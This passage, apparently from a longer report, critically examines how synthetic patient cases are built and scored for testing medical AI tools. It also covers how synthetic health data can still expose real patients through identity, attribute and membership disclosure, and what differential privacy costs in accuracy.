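In SynSUM, the network first sets whether the patient has pneumonia, which fixes the reference answer, and GPT-4o then writes the note. Rabaey and colleagues kept the diagnosis out of the prompt because a doctor taking notes during a visit would not know it yet. The diagnosis still affects the wording, since the prompt describes each symptom with a phrase that suits its cause. A cough may be described as "attack-related" if it comes from asthma, or as lasting "for over 7 days" if it comes from pneumonia.

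The team intended the notes mainly for testing programs that extract symptoms from text, with the record as the reference answer. Such tests often use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Real notes leave things out, so the team prompts GPT-4o to mention pain for only 75% of the patients who have it. For the other 25%, the note doesn't mention pain, but the reference answer is still "pain". A program that reads perfectly and never guesses would have 100% precision, 75% recall and an F1 score of 0.86. One of the team's simple classifiers scored 0.84, so most of its apparent errors on pain probably come from these omissions rather than poor reading.

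In Deng, Martin and colleagues' *CPGPrompt* (2026), the answer is more visible in the vignettes. The system converts a clinical guideline into a decision tree, which GPT-4o follows for each patient by answering yes-or-no questions. To test it, the team had another language model write 323 vignettes from the same trees, covering headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer. One branch concerns thunderclap headache, a severe headache that peaks almost at once and requires emergency referral. The prompt for this branch told the writing model to state that the patient had a thunderclap headache and to leave out anything that might suggest another kind. GPT-4o then had to answer whether the patient had one.

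The developer also has little control over the rest of the case, as the resulting vignette shows. The model invented a 36-year-old woman whose pain began while she was reading, and gave her a normal brain scan and yellow spinal fluid. Deng and colleagues print two versions with nearly identical evidence. In one she has bleeding around the brain, while in the other the possible causes include an aneurysm that has not burst. Yellow spinal fluid is a sign of bleeding, so the second ending fits the evidence badly. The reference answer is emergency referral in both versions, so the score would not reveal the problem.

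Clinicians who assign the answer afterwards can catch such errors, because they judge what the finished case contains. But the score then depends on which clinicians decide and how ties are settled, as Verily's test showed.

A reference answer taken from a real outcome does not depend on how anyone reads the case. *MTDiag* (2026) includes de-identified records of real emergency visits from MIMIC-IV and uses the discharge diagnosis as the reference answer. However, a language model that imitates users writes the patient's messages to the chatbot. The benchmark also includes synthetic cases from DDXPlus, which covers 49 diseases, and published case reports of unusual illnesses. A discharge diagnosis can be an unfair standard for judging a chatbot, because hospital staff may have reached it through blood tests and scans that the chatbot never sees. The diagnosis can also be wrong. Rabaey and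 colleagues point out that billing needs often determine which parts of a hospital record receive codes.

### How MedPI scores a conversation

A whole consultation has no single correct answer, so someone has to judge it. In MedPI, nine language models played the doctor with 366 synthetic patients. Each model had up to three conversations with each patient, and started with only the patient's name and the reason for the visit. The 7,097 conversations had a median length of 13 messages, and the program stopped any that reached 50.

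Gemini 2.5 models judged the conversations on up to 105 points, such as whether the doctor considered rare diseases or checked for unsafe medicines. For each group of related points, a model first wrote an imaginary committee's discussion of the conversation. In a separate prompt, a model then used this discussion to score each point from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary). Writing the discussion may bring more arguments into the scoring, but the opinions are not independent, because models from one family wrote all sides.

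Fajardo and colleagues say the judges receive the conversation, the criteria and the committee's discussion, but do not list the patient packet. Without the packet, a judge can assess whether the doctor asked sensible questions, but cannot check whether the doctor missed a condition the patient never mentioned.

GPT-5 averaged 60–70% on core medical competence and patient safety, which is better than it looks because a score of 3 out of 4 converts to 67% on this scale. Most models did badly on differential diagnosis, which means listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms. But only 24 of the 366 patients came for a diagnosis, and all of them had anxiety or depression, so this is weak evidence about diagnosis in general. Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the judges agree with medical experts. They also note that the Gemini judges may be biased, because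 Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the nine models being scored.

### The circularity objection

Critics can object that such tests are partly circular. The argument has five premises:

1. Whoever writes the case already knows the answer.
2. A writer who knows the answer includes details that point to it and leaves out details that point elsewhere.
3. The tool then only has to recognise a textbook description, which is easier than diagnosing a real patient.
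4. If one family of models both writes and answers the case, the writer's idea of a typical patient matches the tool's.
5. If the same family also judges the answer, it may approve mistakes that it would make itself.

If all five hold, a high score may show little more than that a model agrees with itself.

In at least some tests, writers who know the answer select the evidence. Deng and colleagues' prompt required them to. The NHS England pipeline has a similar effect because it has no option yet for a patient whose doctors first suspect the wrong disease. Poulett and colleagues list adding one as a future improvement.

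There is some evidence that this selection makes cases easier. Deng and colleagues also wrote contrastive vignettes, which include one condition and explicitly rule out another. The table gives the F1 score for choosing the correct action, averaged over all possible actions.

| Guideline | One clear condition | One condition present, another ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Headache | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Lower back pain | 0.85 | 0.79 |
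| Prostate cancer | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Scores were lower on the contrastive vignettes for all three guidelines, although the two kinds of vignette may also call for different actions. The headache results also count against a simple version of the objection, because they show that an obvious clue does not guarantee a correct answer. The prompt told the writer to name the condition, yet the system scored only 0.51, partly because it often stopped too early in the decision tree.

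Deng and colleagues instead emphasise that the system never missed a patient who needed referral. But 98 of the 128 headache vignettes needed one, so a program that referred everybody would also have perfect recall, and its F1 score would be 0.87, compared with the system's 0.90. All 99 back pain vignettes counted as referrals, so referring everybody would have matched the system's perfect score.

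Models also do much better on exam questions than on published case reports, which are longer and less formulaic. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites scores for OpenAI's o3 of 93.3% on exam-style vignettes and 51.1% on case reports. The tidier writing of exam questions can explain only part of this gap, because case reports also tend to describe difficult cases. In the test, 26.4% of the case reports had a wrong option very close to the right one, compared with 12.5% of the exam vignettes.

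Rabaey and colleagues' notes allow a cleaner comparison because GPT-4o also rewrote each one in a compact style with many abbreviations. With the compact notes, the text classifier's F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.78 for pain and from 0.97 to 0.94 for breathlessness, but hardly changed for nasal symptoms. Both versions describe the same patients, so the fall comes from the rewriting, which may also have dropped a few details.

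None of these studies measures the effect of using the same model family to write the cases and as the tool being tested. To measure it, a developer could have models A and B each write cases from the same records, then have both models answer all the cases. Suppose A scores 90% and B 82% on A's cases, and A scores 80% and B 84% on B's. A leads by 8 points on its own cases and trails by 4 on B's, so the two models' combined advantage on their own cases is 12 points. Comparing both models on both sets separates this advantage from general differences in the models' ability or the cases' difficulty.

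### Independent authors, other models and blinded review

If people write the cases instead of a model, no model is tested on cases it wrote. In Nkansah and colleagues' Polish test, outside clinicians wrote the cases. They were separate from the physicians who took the test and the staff who tuned Doctorina, and the reference answers stayed hidden during the test. But the clinicians wrote each case for a diagnosis they knew, so they may have made the clues too neat.

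A cheaper option is to use different models for different roles. In *MTDiag*, for example, one model writes the patient's words and another makes the diagnosis. This removes patterns peculiar to one model family, but is less likely to remove those that all models share, since they are trained on many of the same textbooks and websites.

Blinded clinicians can check whether cases look real. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), clinicians made 707 judgements about whether a case was real or synthetic. They recognised synthetic cases 86.4% of the time but mistook real cases for synthetic 36.5% of the time. Their average accuracy across the two kinds was 74.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. They noticed polished language, speakers who never interrupted each other, invented medicines, and patients whose details did not match their charts.

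*Syn-STARTS* (2025) reports the opposite for short triage cases, which three experts could not tell from cases written by other experts. Language models' accuracy on the synthetic cases correlated at 0.92 with their accuracy on the expert cases, with 54 cases in each set. This supports using the synthetic cases in place of the expert ones to rank models, but does not show that the scores themselves match, because the correlation would be just as high if every model scored 15 points better on the synthetic set. It also does not rule out circularity, because the experts who wrote the comparison cases knew the answers too.

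Reviewers need to compare each case with the record and the reference answer, because a case that sounds real can still contain serious mistakes. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that errors in synthetic text often make sense in their immediate context, so they pass checks of fluency. Deng and colleagues had three clinicians check 30 of their 323 vignettes for logical errors. The clinicians found no major ones, but a random sample of 30 would miss a problem affecting 5% of the vignettes about a fifth of the time.

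### Philips and the UK regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, studied several of these problems with Philips Healthcare in a pilot described in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). From May 2024 to March 2025, companies in the pilot tested AI products with the regulator's help but without seeking approval. Philips was developing AutoImpression, which reads the findings in a radiology report and writes the "impression", the short summary for other doctors. Philips wanted more test reports with abnormal findings.

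Philips started with radiology reports from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. A language model wrote 4,000 synthetic reports. Each kept the structure, scan type and reason for the scan from a real report but described different findings. Another model then wrote impressions for the real and synthetic reports. A language model scored these impressions from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness (whether the findings support every statement).

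To test the judge, Philips planted errors in 20 real and 20 synthetic reports. It altered each report in five ways, such as swapping left and right, naming the wrong organ or reversing a negative finding, which produced 100 altered reports in each set. Philips also made five variants of each of 20 reports that were meant to be harmless, to see whether the judge would ignore the changes. Some variants changed only single characters, but others changed the organ, the side of the body or the patient's gender. Changing the organ or side is not harmless, so it is unclear how the judge should have responded.

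The team had five hypotheses, but the report contains numerical results for only one.

| Hypothesis | Published result |
|---|---|
| Impressions are equally good for real and synthetic reports | No comparison of scores |
| Automated evaluation finds similar errors in real and synthetic data | No figures |
| A language model can judge performance and safety | Two radiologists agreed with 75% of its scores |
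| The judge detects planted errors | No detection rate |
| The judge ignores changes without clinical meaning | No figures |

The missing detection rate matters most for safety. With 100 altered reports in each set, Philips could have estimated it to within about 10 percentage points.

Philips compared the synthetic reports with the originals on medical content and style. For content, it first used software to extract diagnosis codes from both sets. The distributions of codes differed noticeably, and several codes appeared only in the synthetic reports. Philips counted this as a success because it had asked for different findings. It then used BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, to compare the meaning of each synthetic report with its original. Most pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means identical meaning. For style, it measured shared phrasing, grammar, and word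 and sentence length. Philips set no threshold for any of these measures, so no result could have counted as a failure.

Two radiologists also rated 20 pairs of reports for similarity, to test whether the automatic measures matched expert opinion. The radiologists' ratings did not correlate with each other, except for a negative correlation (−0.52) on how professional the language of the real reports was. Philips nevertheless averaged their ratings and compared the averages with the automatic measures. The correlation between BioBERT and the rated similarity of content was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.71, so there may be no relationship. Shared phrasing had a correlation of 0.44 with rated similarity in how understandable the reports were, but its confidence interval began just above zero, at 0.002. MHRA concludes that BioBERT and the diagnosis codes "effectively captured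 clinical differences", which is more than these results support.

The evidence about the judge is better. Two radiologists, who could not see each other's answers, marked whether they agreed with each of the judge's scores for 70 impressions.

| Quality | Radiologist 1 agreed | Radiologist 2 agreed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52 of 70 | 53 of 70 | 75% |
| Clarity | 63 of 70 | 54 of 70 | 84% |
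| Groundedness | 53 of 70 | 56 of 70 | 78% |
| Completeness | 46 of 70 | 45 of 70 | 65% |

Completeness came out worst, and a summary that omits a finding could cause serious harm. The judge tended to treat omissions as a lack of groundedness, while the radiologists counted them under completeness. When the radiologists gave their own scores from 0 to 10, they showed fair to good agreement with the judge but only fair agreement with each other.

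The judge often gave high scores such as 9. It also favoured impressions that recommended further steps, even when the radiologists considered a recommendation, such as surgery, inappropriate. This is an example of the risk in the circularity objection, because a summarising tool that habitually adds recommendations will score well with a judge that has this preference, even when the recommendations are inappropriate.

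MHRA also reports, without giving a source, that MIMIC-IV was part of the training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model used in the study. If this is true, the model may have been trained on the reports used to build the test. The team did not have time to assess the clinical accuracy of AutoImpression itself.

In its blog post *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the MHRA called the results promising but acknowledged the judge's limitations. The programme report recommends guidance on the quality of synthetic data and on the use of language models in testing. It also suggests pass/fail criteria for prompts that lead to significant clinical errors, because an average quality score can hide such errors. If nine impressions score 9 and one that names the wrong kidney scores 2, the average is still 8.3.

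## How synthetic data can expose a real person

Health agencies in the United States, Britain, France, the Netherlands and South Korea offer synthetic datasets to researchers. *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* describes a general assumption that such data carry little risk of revealing anyone's identity. The assumption is reasonable for cases built from published totals, but weaker when a generator was trained on individual records or a language model rewrote those records.

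### Three kinds of disclosure

In a hypothetical example, an addiction clinic has 3,000 patients, including a 47-year-old woman with a transplanted heart and acromegaly, a rare hormone disorder that enlarges the hands and face. The clinic fits a generator to its patients' records and publishes 3,000 synthetic ones. One describes a 46-year-old woman with a transplanted heart, acromegaly and hepatitis C. If a former colleague of the real patient reads the file, three kinds of harm can follow.

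- **Identity disclosure** means recognising a person in the data. The colleague notices the transplant and the acromegaly and realises who the record describes.
- **Attribute disclosure** means learning a new fact about a known person. The colleague already knew about the transplant and the acromegaly, but not about the hepatitis C.
- **Membership inference** means working out whether a particular person's record was in the source data. The colleague concludes that the woman attended the addiction clinic, which could harm her even if the hepatitis C were the generator's invention.

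Someone who attempts membership inference may already know a great deal about the patient. *De-identification is not enough*, which compares de-identified and synthetic clinical notes, assumes that the attacker has the patient's original record. Such an attacker can learn only whether the patient was in the source dataset, so the harm depends on what membership in that dataset reveals. Taking part in NHANES reveals little about someone's health, but *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* gives the example of a dataset in which everyone has HIV.

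### HIPAA and what it leaves in the data

Under HIPAA, a US hospital can de-identify records by Safe Harbor or Expert Determination (HHS, *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information*, 2012). Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes eighteen categories of information, such as names, street addresses and exact dates, and must not know of a way to identify someone from what remains. Under Expert Determination, an expert certifies that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", even with other reasonably available information (*HIPAA De-identification Expert*, a consultant's page).

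Neither route has a separate rule for synthetic data. Safe Harbor suits such data poorly because its list of eighteen categories does not include diagnoses. The synthetic record of the woman with acromegaly contains nothing on the list. An expert could consider how rare her combination of conditions is and who is likely to read the file.

NHANES data show how much identifying information can remain in a dataset that contains nothing Safe Harbor forbids. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used data from 14,451 participants who wore a motion sensor on the hip for a week between 2003 and 2006. A program was trained on each person's activity from Monday to Wednesday, along with their record number and six demographic facts: age, sex, education, household income, ethnicity and country of birth. It then had to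 match each person's Thursday and Friday data to the right record number.

| Information the program could use | Adults matched correctly, 2003–2004 |
|---|---|
| Activity only | 5.9% |
| Activity, age and sex | 32.0% |
| Six demographic facts only | 81.2% |
| Activity and six demographic facts | 94.9% |

The results for 2005–2006 were similar, and the program matched about 86% of children across the two surveys. Using activity data alone, it matched about 280 of the 4,720 adults, while guessing would match about one. The study is about activity data, but most of the program's accuracy came from ordinary demographic facts.

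Na and colleagues matched record numbers rather than names. They argue that this is mathematically equivalent to matching names, which is true if someone has a list of names with the same facts, as an employer with data from a staff fitness programme might. But the demographic facts in this test came from one interview, so they were identical in both halves of the week, and everyone appeared in both halves. When a quarter of the people in each half were missing from the other, the program still gave the right answer for 90.5% of adults, including correct reports of "no match".

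Identifying a participant is much harder for someone who does not know who took part in the survey. A participant can be the only one of the 4,720 adults with a particular set of six facts and still share all six with many people elsewhere in the country. The 81.2% therefore measures how distinctive participants are within the survey, not the share a stranger could identify.

### The tests in Europe and Britain

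The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on how to decide whether data are anonymous. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), sets out three criteria.

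| Criterion | What it requires | The woman with acromegaly |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of values relates to a single person | Her transplant and acromegaly form such a combination |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | A news story about her transplant might match |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data | A reader could infer her hepatitis C or her visits to the clinic |

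Data that meet all three criteria count as anonymous. Data that fail any of them may still be anonymous, but the holder has to analyse them further to find out. The chance of identifying someone need not be zero, but it must be insignificant for every person in the dataset. The clinic's data are therefore not anonymous if one patient is exposed, even if the other 2,999 are safe.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) draft explicitly mentions synthetic data. The data fail its No Inference criterion if someone can query them to learn something new and meaningful about a particular person. Learning that people with transplants often have a certain complication would not count, even if that person has had a transplant, because it is general knowledge. To separate the two cases, the EDPB suggests generating the data twice, with and without the person's record. If only the data generated with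 the record support the conclusion, the conclusion depends on that record. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a procedure's output, builds on the same comparison.

The EDPB also says that contracts can only complement technical protection, so by its approach a use agreement such as PhysioNet's would not by itself make the records anonymous.

Britain's version of the GDPR has no general exemption for synthetic data. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* describes a 2023 report, commissioned by the MHRA, on when synthetic health data might be personal data. It concludes that developers may still have to consider privacy. British guidance also tests whether a "motivated intruder", a determined person with ordinary skills and resources, could identify someone. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026)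 applies this test to generators and argues that claims of anonymity should account for what the underlying model can reveal. This matters most if a developer releases the generator itself, because outsiders can then generate as many records as they like.

### "No synthetic row is a real person"

The usual argument for the safety of synthetic data has three premises:

1. A program generated every row, so no row is a real person's record.
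2. A row that is not a real person's record cannot reveal anything about a real person.
3. A file can expose someone only through a row that describes them.

If all three are true, nobody is exposed.

The first premise is true about where the rows came from, but the rows can still contain a real person's details. The clinic's generator reproduced the woman's record with her age changed by one year, so although the row may be new, it still corresponds to a single real person.

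The second premise is false for her, although it holds for many other patients. Suppose the file also contains a 60-year-old man with high blood pressure and alcohol dependence who exactly matches a real patient. The clinic treats many such men, so the generator would have produced this row even without that patient's record. But without the woman's record, the combination of a transplanted heart and acromegaly would almost certainly not appear in the file. The privacy risk therefore comes from how much one person's record affects the output, and a close match is only a rough sign of this.

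The colleague cannot tell which details are real. The age is wrong, so the hepatitis C may be wrong too. Such uncertainty can protect people. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attack correctly infers one employee's salary but does not count as effective, because nobody can tell whose salary it is. Uncertainty protects the woman less, because her two rare conditions show whom the row resembles. Even if the hepatitis C is invented, a colleague who believes it may treat her differently.

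A real example shows that the third premise is also false. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) studied a sample of US census data in which only one person was born in the Netherlands. They trained many copies of CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, with and without this person's record. Someone born in the Netherlands appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when the record was included and in none when it was left out. The synthetic people with this birthplace were not otherwise especially similar to the real person, yet their presence revealed that the record was in the source data.

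The argument supports only a narrower claim, that synthetic data do not expose patients whose removal from the source data would leave the output almost unchanged. This claim covers many people, but the developer has to check which patients it does not cover.

### How often attacks on synthetic tables succeed

Researchers measure membership inference by testing whether an attack can distinguish people in the source data (members) from similar people outside it. An AUROC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. AUROC is an average, so it can be close to 0.5 even when a few members are easy to detect. Many studies therefore also report the share of members detected at a low false alarm rate.

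Yao and colleagues tested three generators on two census datasets and one bank dataset. In most of the nine pairings of generator and dataset, attacks on 100 unusual people reached an AUROC of at least 0.6 for a significant share, and at least 0.8 for some. For the Bayesian network trained on US census data, the team attacked all 1,000 people in the source data. The AUROC was at least 0.6 for 200 people, including 54 for whom it was at least 0.8, and the attack did little better than guessing for the other 800.

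These figures assume an attacker who knows the type of generator and has similar data on other people. Few outsiders have comparable hospital records, so the attacks are better suited to finding weaknesses before release than to predicting what a curious colleague could do. But the EDPB warns that AI agents are likely to reduce the time and cost of such attacks.

A language model can also generate synthetic rows from real ones in its prompt, without further training. Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, tested this on 35 tables of health, financial and other data, using 32, 64 or 128 real rows at a time. They ran 13 attacks and reported the strongest. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it identified 18.1% of the real rows used when Llama 3.3 70B generated the data, compared with 4.2% to 6.1% for three neural networks trained on the same rows. The rate was highest, at 43.8%, for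 SMOTE, an older method that blends pairs of similar real rows.

The average AUROC with Llama fell from 0.713 with 32 real rows to 0.625 with 128. This is a concern for rare diseases, where developers have few records and the most reason to generate more. Part of the trend may be an artefact, however, because choosing the best of 13 attacks favours those that did well by chance, and chance has a larger effect with 32 people than with 128.

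How far an attacker can rely on a positive result depends on the share of the people checked who were in the source data, just as the predictive value of a medical test depends on prevalence. Suppose an attack correctly flags 18.1% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. About 95% of its positive results would be right if half of the people checked were members, but fewer than 2% would be right if only one in 1,000 was.

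Some studies of medical data find no leakage. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* reports AUROCs of 0.496 to 0.502 for membership attacks, across four diseases and two kinds of generator. This is good evidence that the typical patient was safe from these attacks, but weaker evidence that unusual patients were. If an attack identified two in every 1,000 members with certainty and did no better than chance on everyone else, the AUROC would be 0.501.

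### Distance to the closest real record

Developers often use a cheaper check that doesn't require simulating an attack. For each synthetic record s, they find the most similar real record r in the source data:

distance to closest record (s) = smallest distance(s, r) over all real records r.

The distance between two records adds up their differences in each characteristic, such as age, sex and diagnosis. Some closeness is unavoidable because many patients resemble each other, so developers also measure the distances to the source data from a second group of real patients, whose records were not used to train the generator. They usually compare the two sets of distances at the 5th percentile, the value that 5% of the distances fall below. The synthetic data pass if they are no closer to the source data than the second group's records are.

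Such checks have been common in medicine for years. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) used the distance to protect against copying, alongside simulated attacks. It reported a disclosure risk of 0.258% for one dataset and 0% for two others. The more recent *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* also combines distances with several kinds of attack.

The addiction clinic's file would probably pass. With 3,000 synthetic records, the 5th percentile is roughly the 150th smallest distance, so removing the single near-copy of the woman with acromegaly would hardly change the result. The clinic could publish 100 near-copies and still pass if the other records were far enough from the source. Some developers also count identical rows, but changing a patient's age by one year avoids a match. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data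 Generation* (2026) also states that a lack of exact matches does not establish privacy.

Checking each record's distance separately would detect the privacy risk to the woman, but not to the person born in the Netherlands. Distance measures usually weight all characteristics similarly, so a revealing birthplace counts no more than an ordinary difference in education. The synthetic people born in the Netherlands were not the closest to the real person.

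In seven of Yao and colleagues' nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed both the distance check and a stricter version that also counted identical rows, but the attacks described above still succeeded. In one of the other two, 12% of the datasets failed the stricter check, but the attacks worked just as well on those that passed.

Measuring the distance between synthetic and real records can also overstate the risk. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that this happens when real records cluster together, since a synthetic patient can then be close to a real one without depending on that person's record. A small distance is a good reason to examine a record more closely, but a record can still expose someone when the distance is large. Simulated attacks give better evidence, especially when they target unusual patients, but if one attack fails, another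 might still succeed.

### Language models that learn from clinical records

A language model trained on clinical records can memorise details and later repeat them. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) measured this without endangering anyone by planting secrets in invented records. The researchers generated 5,000 patients with Synthea and added 100 more, each with a made-up identity and a made-up drug name that appeared in no other patient's record. They included 20 of the added patients once, and the others 4, 16, 32 or 64 times.

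The team then trained two language models on different versions of the records. To test for memorisation, they gave each model the beginning of a planted patient's record and compared the probability it assigned to the right drug name with those it assigned to 6,300 other made-up names. A model that had learned nothing about the patient would almost never rank the right name first.

| Training data or method | Right drug ranked first, Qwen3.5-4B | Right drug ranked first, gpt-oss-20b |
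|---|---|---|
| Original records | 86% | 73% |
| Names, addresses and other identifiers removed | 87% | 68% |
| Records paraphrased by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Records rewritten by GPT-5.5 to replace rare details | 5% | 1% |
| Original records with differentially private training | 0% | 0% |

Removing identifiers made almost no difference, because a drug name is not an identifier. Safe Harbor has the same weakness, since it covers the woman's name but not her combination of diseases.

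Repetition made memorisation much worse. After training on the original records, Qwen3.5-4B produced a drug name in 16% of attempts if the name had appeared once in training, and in 99% if it had appeared 64 times. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were about one in 37,000 and 69%. Real patients with long illnesses may be at particular risk, because their notes repeat the same unusual facts at every visit.

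Rewriting greatly reduced the leakage, but the test measured only whether the drug name remained. Zhao and colleagues print one record in full, that of a 29-year-old woman with heart disease. When GPT-5.5 replaced the rare details, it changed her name, address and age, turned her bypass operation into a less invasive procedure, and removed the drug. It kept her miscarriage, obesity, anaemia, coronary disease and pneumonia from COVID-19, and described her criminal record as "legal involvement". This rewrite would pass the test, although a relative of a real patient with this history might recognise her. The instruction to replace rare details also targets exactly the kind of secret the team planted. Five of the six authors work for OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5.

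The study measures what a model reveals after training on rewritten records. Publishing the rewritten records, for example as test cases, is riskier because readers can see every detail that survived. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) show how much detail can survive in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They had three small language models rephrase 4.6 million de-identified notes from MIMIC-IV and an earlier version of the database, then checked a sample for facts from the originals.

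Mistral's rephrased notes kept 81% of the facts in the originals, and Llama's kept 59%. For notes of more than 2,000 words, Llama kept only 31% when it rephrased the whole note at once, but 79% when it rephrased the note in short pieces. Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement because they wanted to preserve clinical information. It also exposes the patient more, since the facts that make a note useful are largely those that make it recognisable. The models sometimes invented names and dates where the originals had none, and an invented name could belong to a real person who was never in the hospital.

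### Which synthetic cases expose people most

The five kinds of synthetic case differ widely in exposure. The table ranks them from least to most.

| Kind of case | How it could expose a real person |
|---|---|
| Sampled from published totals | A total may cover only one or two people |
| Record from a simulator | The statistics behind a rule may come from very few patients |
| Hand-written vignette | The author may describe a memorable patient |
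| Record from a model trained on real records | The model may reproduce an unusual patient or reveal membership |
| Rephrased real note | Most of one patient's history may survive |

Even synthetic data generated only from totals can expose a real person. Suppose one of the 1,000 people in a source has a very rare disease. A program that draws 1,000 cases from the exact totals has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including the disease at least once. If it draws each characteristic independently, the disease will usually appear with the wrong age and sex, but its presence still reveals that someone in the source had it. Developers can avoid this by using only totals that cover many people.

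Vignettes rank below simulators in safety because outsiders cannot easily check where a clinician's idea came from, although a vignette written purely from general knowledge exposes nobody. The order of the middle three can change. The Synthea module extracted from German cancer records may reveal more than a careful vignette, while a generator trained on millions of ordinary records may reveal very little about most of the patients. A language model given real rows in its prompt belongs with the trained generators, and Byun and colleagues' results for Llama put it among the riskier ones.

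The privacy risk of sampling whole rows from NHANES falls between that of trained generators and that of rephrased notes. Each row is one real person's de-identified record, so that person's membership in the source data is certain, and Na and colleagues' results show how distinctive the row's demographic facts can be. But the row contains no doctor's account of an illness, and reusing it in a test case reveals little that was not already public. A rephrased MIMIC note, by contrast, may make public facts that only vetted researchers could see before.

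## What privacy protection costs in accuracy

The addiction clinic could protect the woman with acromegaly by deleting her record, making its details less precise, or adding random noise to everything the clinic publishes. Each method makes the data less accurate, especially for unusual patients, who are often the ones a tester most needs.

### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy compares what a procedure would produce with and without one person's record. Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025), in *Aim High, Stay Private*, give a definition that amounts to

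Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

M is the procedure, such as a program that generates synthetic patients. D₁ and D₂ are two versions of the source data that differ by one person's record. S is any set of possible outputs, such as all the files that contain someone with acromegaly, and Pr is the probability that the output belongs to that set. The constant e is about 2.718. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how far apart the probabilities for D₁ and D₂ may be. The inequality must hold for every person and every set of outputs, and also when D₁ and D₂ are swapped.

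When ε is 0.1, including one person's record can make an output at most 1.1 times as likely. This factor rises to 2.7 when ε is 1 and to 148 when ε is 5. A common variant adds a very small number, δ, to the upper limit on the output's probability, which loosens the limit for rare events.

An article in the Survey Statistician (2026) expresses the same limit in terms of a statistical test. An attack with a false alarm rate of α can detect at most a fraction e^ε × α of the people in the source data. With an ε of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, that is 2.7%, far below the 18.1% that Byun and colleagues' strongest attack achieved on Llama's synthetic rows. With an ε of 5 and the same false alarm rate, the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit.

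### Noise in a single count

Suppose the clinic wants to publish how many patients it has. One person can change the count by at most 1, so a small amount of noise can hide anyone's presence. The usual method, as explained by NIST, the US standards agency, is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution (symmetrical, with a sharp peak at zero) whose scale is 1/ε. The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1 and 14 when ε is 0.1. It doesn't depend on the size of the group.

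| Patients in the group | Typical error, ε = 1 | Typical error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 5% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 471% |

If the clinic has three heart transplant patients, an ε of 0.1 could easily change that count to 17 or −11. The count has a 37% chance of becoming negative, in which case a program would normally replace it with zero. A generator that relied on this count would then produce no transplant patients.

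Synthetic data can closely match the size of a small minority group but misstate how common each disease is within it. With an ε of 1, a count of 30 patients from one ethnic group is typically off by only 5%. But if those patients are split among ten main diagnoses, with three patients each, the count for each diagnosis is typically off by 47%.

Noise can also add patients who don't exist. Suppose the clinic's table includes 1,000 combinations of characteristics that none of its 3,000 patients has. With an ε of 1, noise turns about half of these zeros into positive numbers and the rest into negative ones. The program replaces the negative numbers with zero, and the positive ones add up to about 500 patients. One in seven synthetic patients would then have a combination the clinic has never seen. The developer could discard every count below 10, but that would also discard the three transplant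 patients.

*CoRTeC* (2026) gives an example from a synthetic version of census data. In groups of 150 people, the smallest the method uses, the noise in a rate has a standard deviation of about 0.1 when ε is 2, so a true rate of 30% could easily come out as 20% or 40%. The standard deviation grows to about 0.2 when ε is 1. When ε is 0.5, it is about 0.4, and the rate is almost useless to a developer. A single count with an ε of 2 would be off by about 0.5% of a group of 150. The error here is about 20 times larger, probably because one privacy budget has to cover many counts.

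### How repeated queries use up the budget

If the clinic answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and reduce the typical error from 1.4 to 0.14, which would reveal the true count. Privacy losses therefore add up, so two answers, each with an ε of 1, use a total privacy budget of 2.

To publish 30 counts with a total ε of 1, the clinic can give each count a thirtieth of the budget, but this raises the typical error of each from 1.4 to 42. NIST describes a more accurate option for groups that do not overlap. If the 30 counts are for different age groups, each patient affects only one count, so every count can use the full budget and the typical error stays at 1.4. The errors accumulate when the counts are added together, so the sum of all 30 is typically off by about 8.

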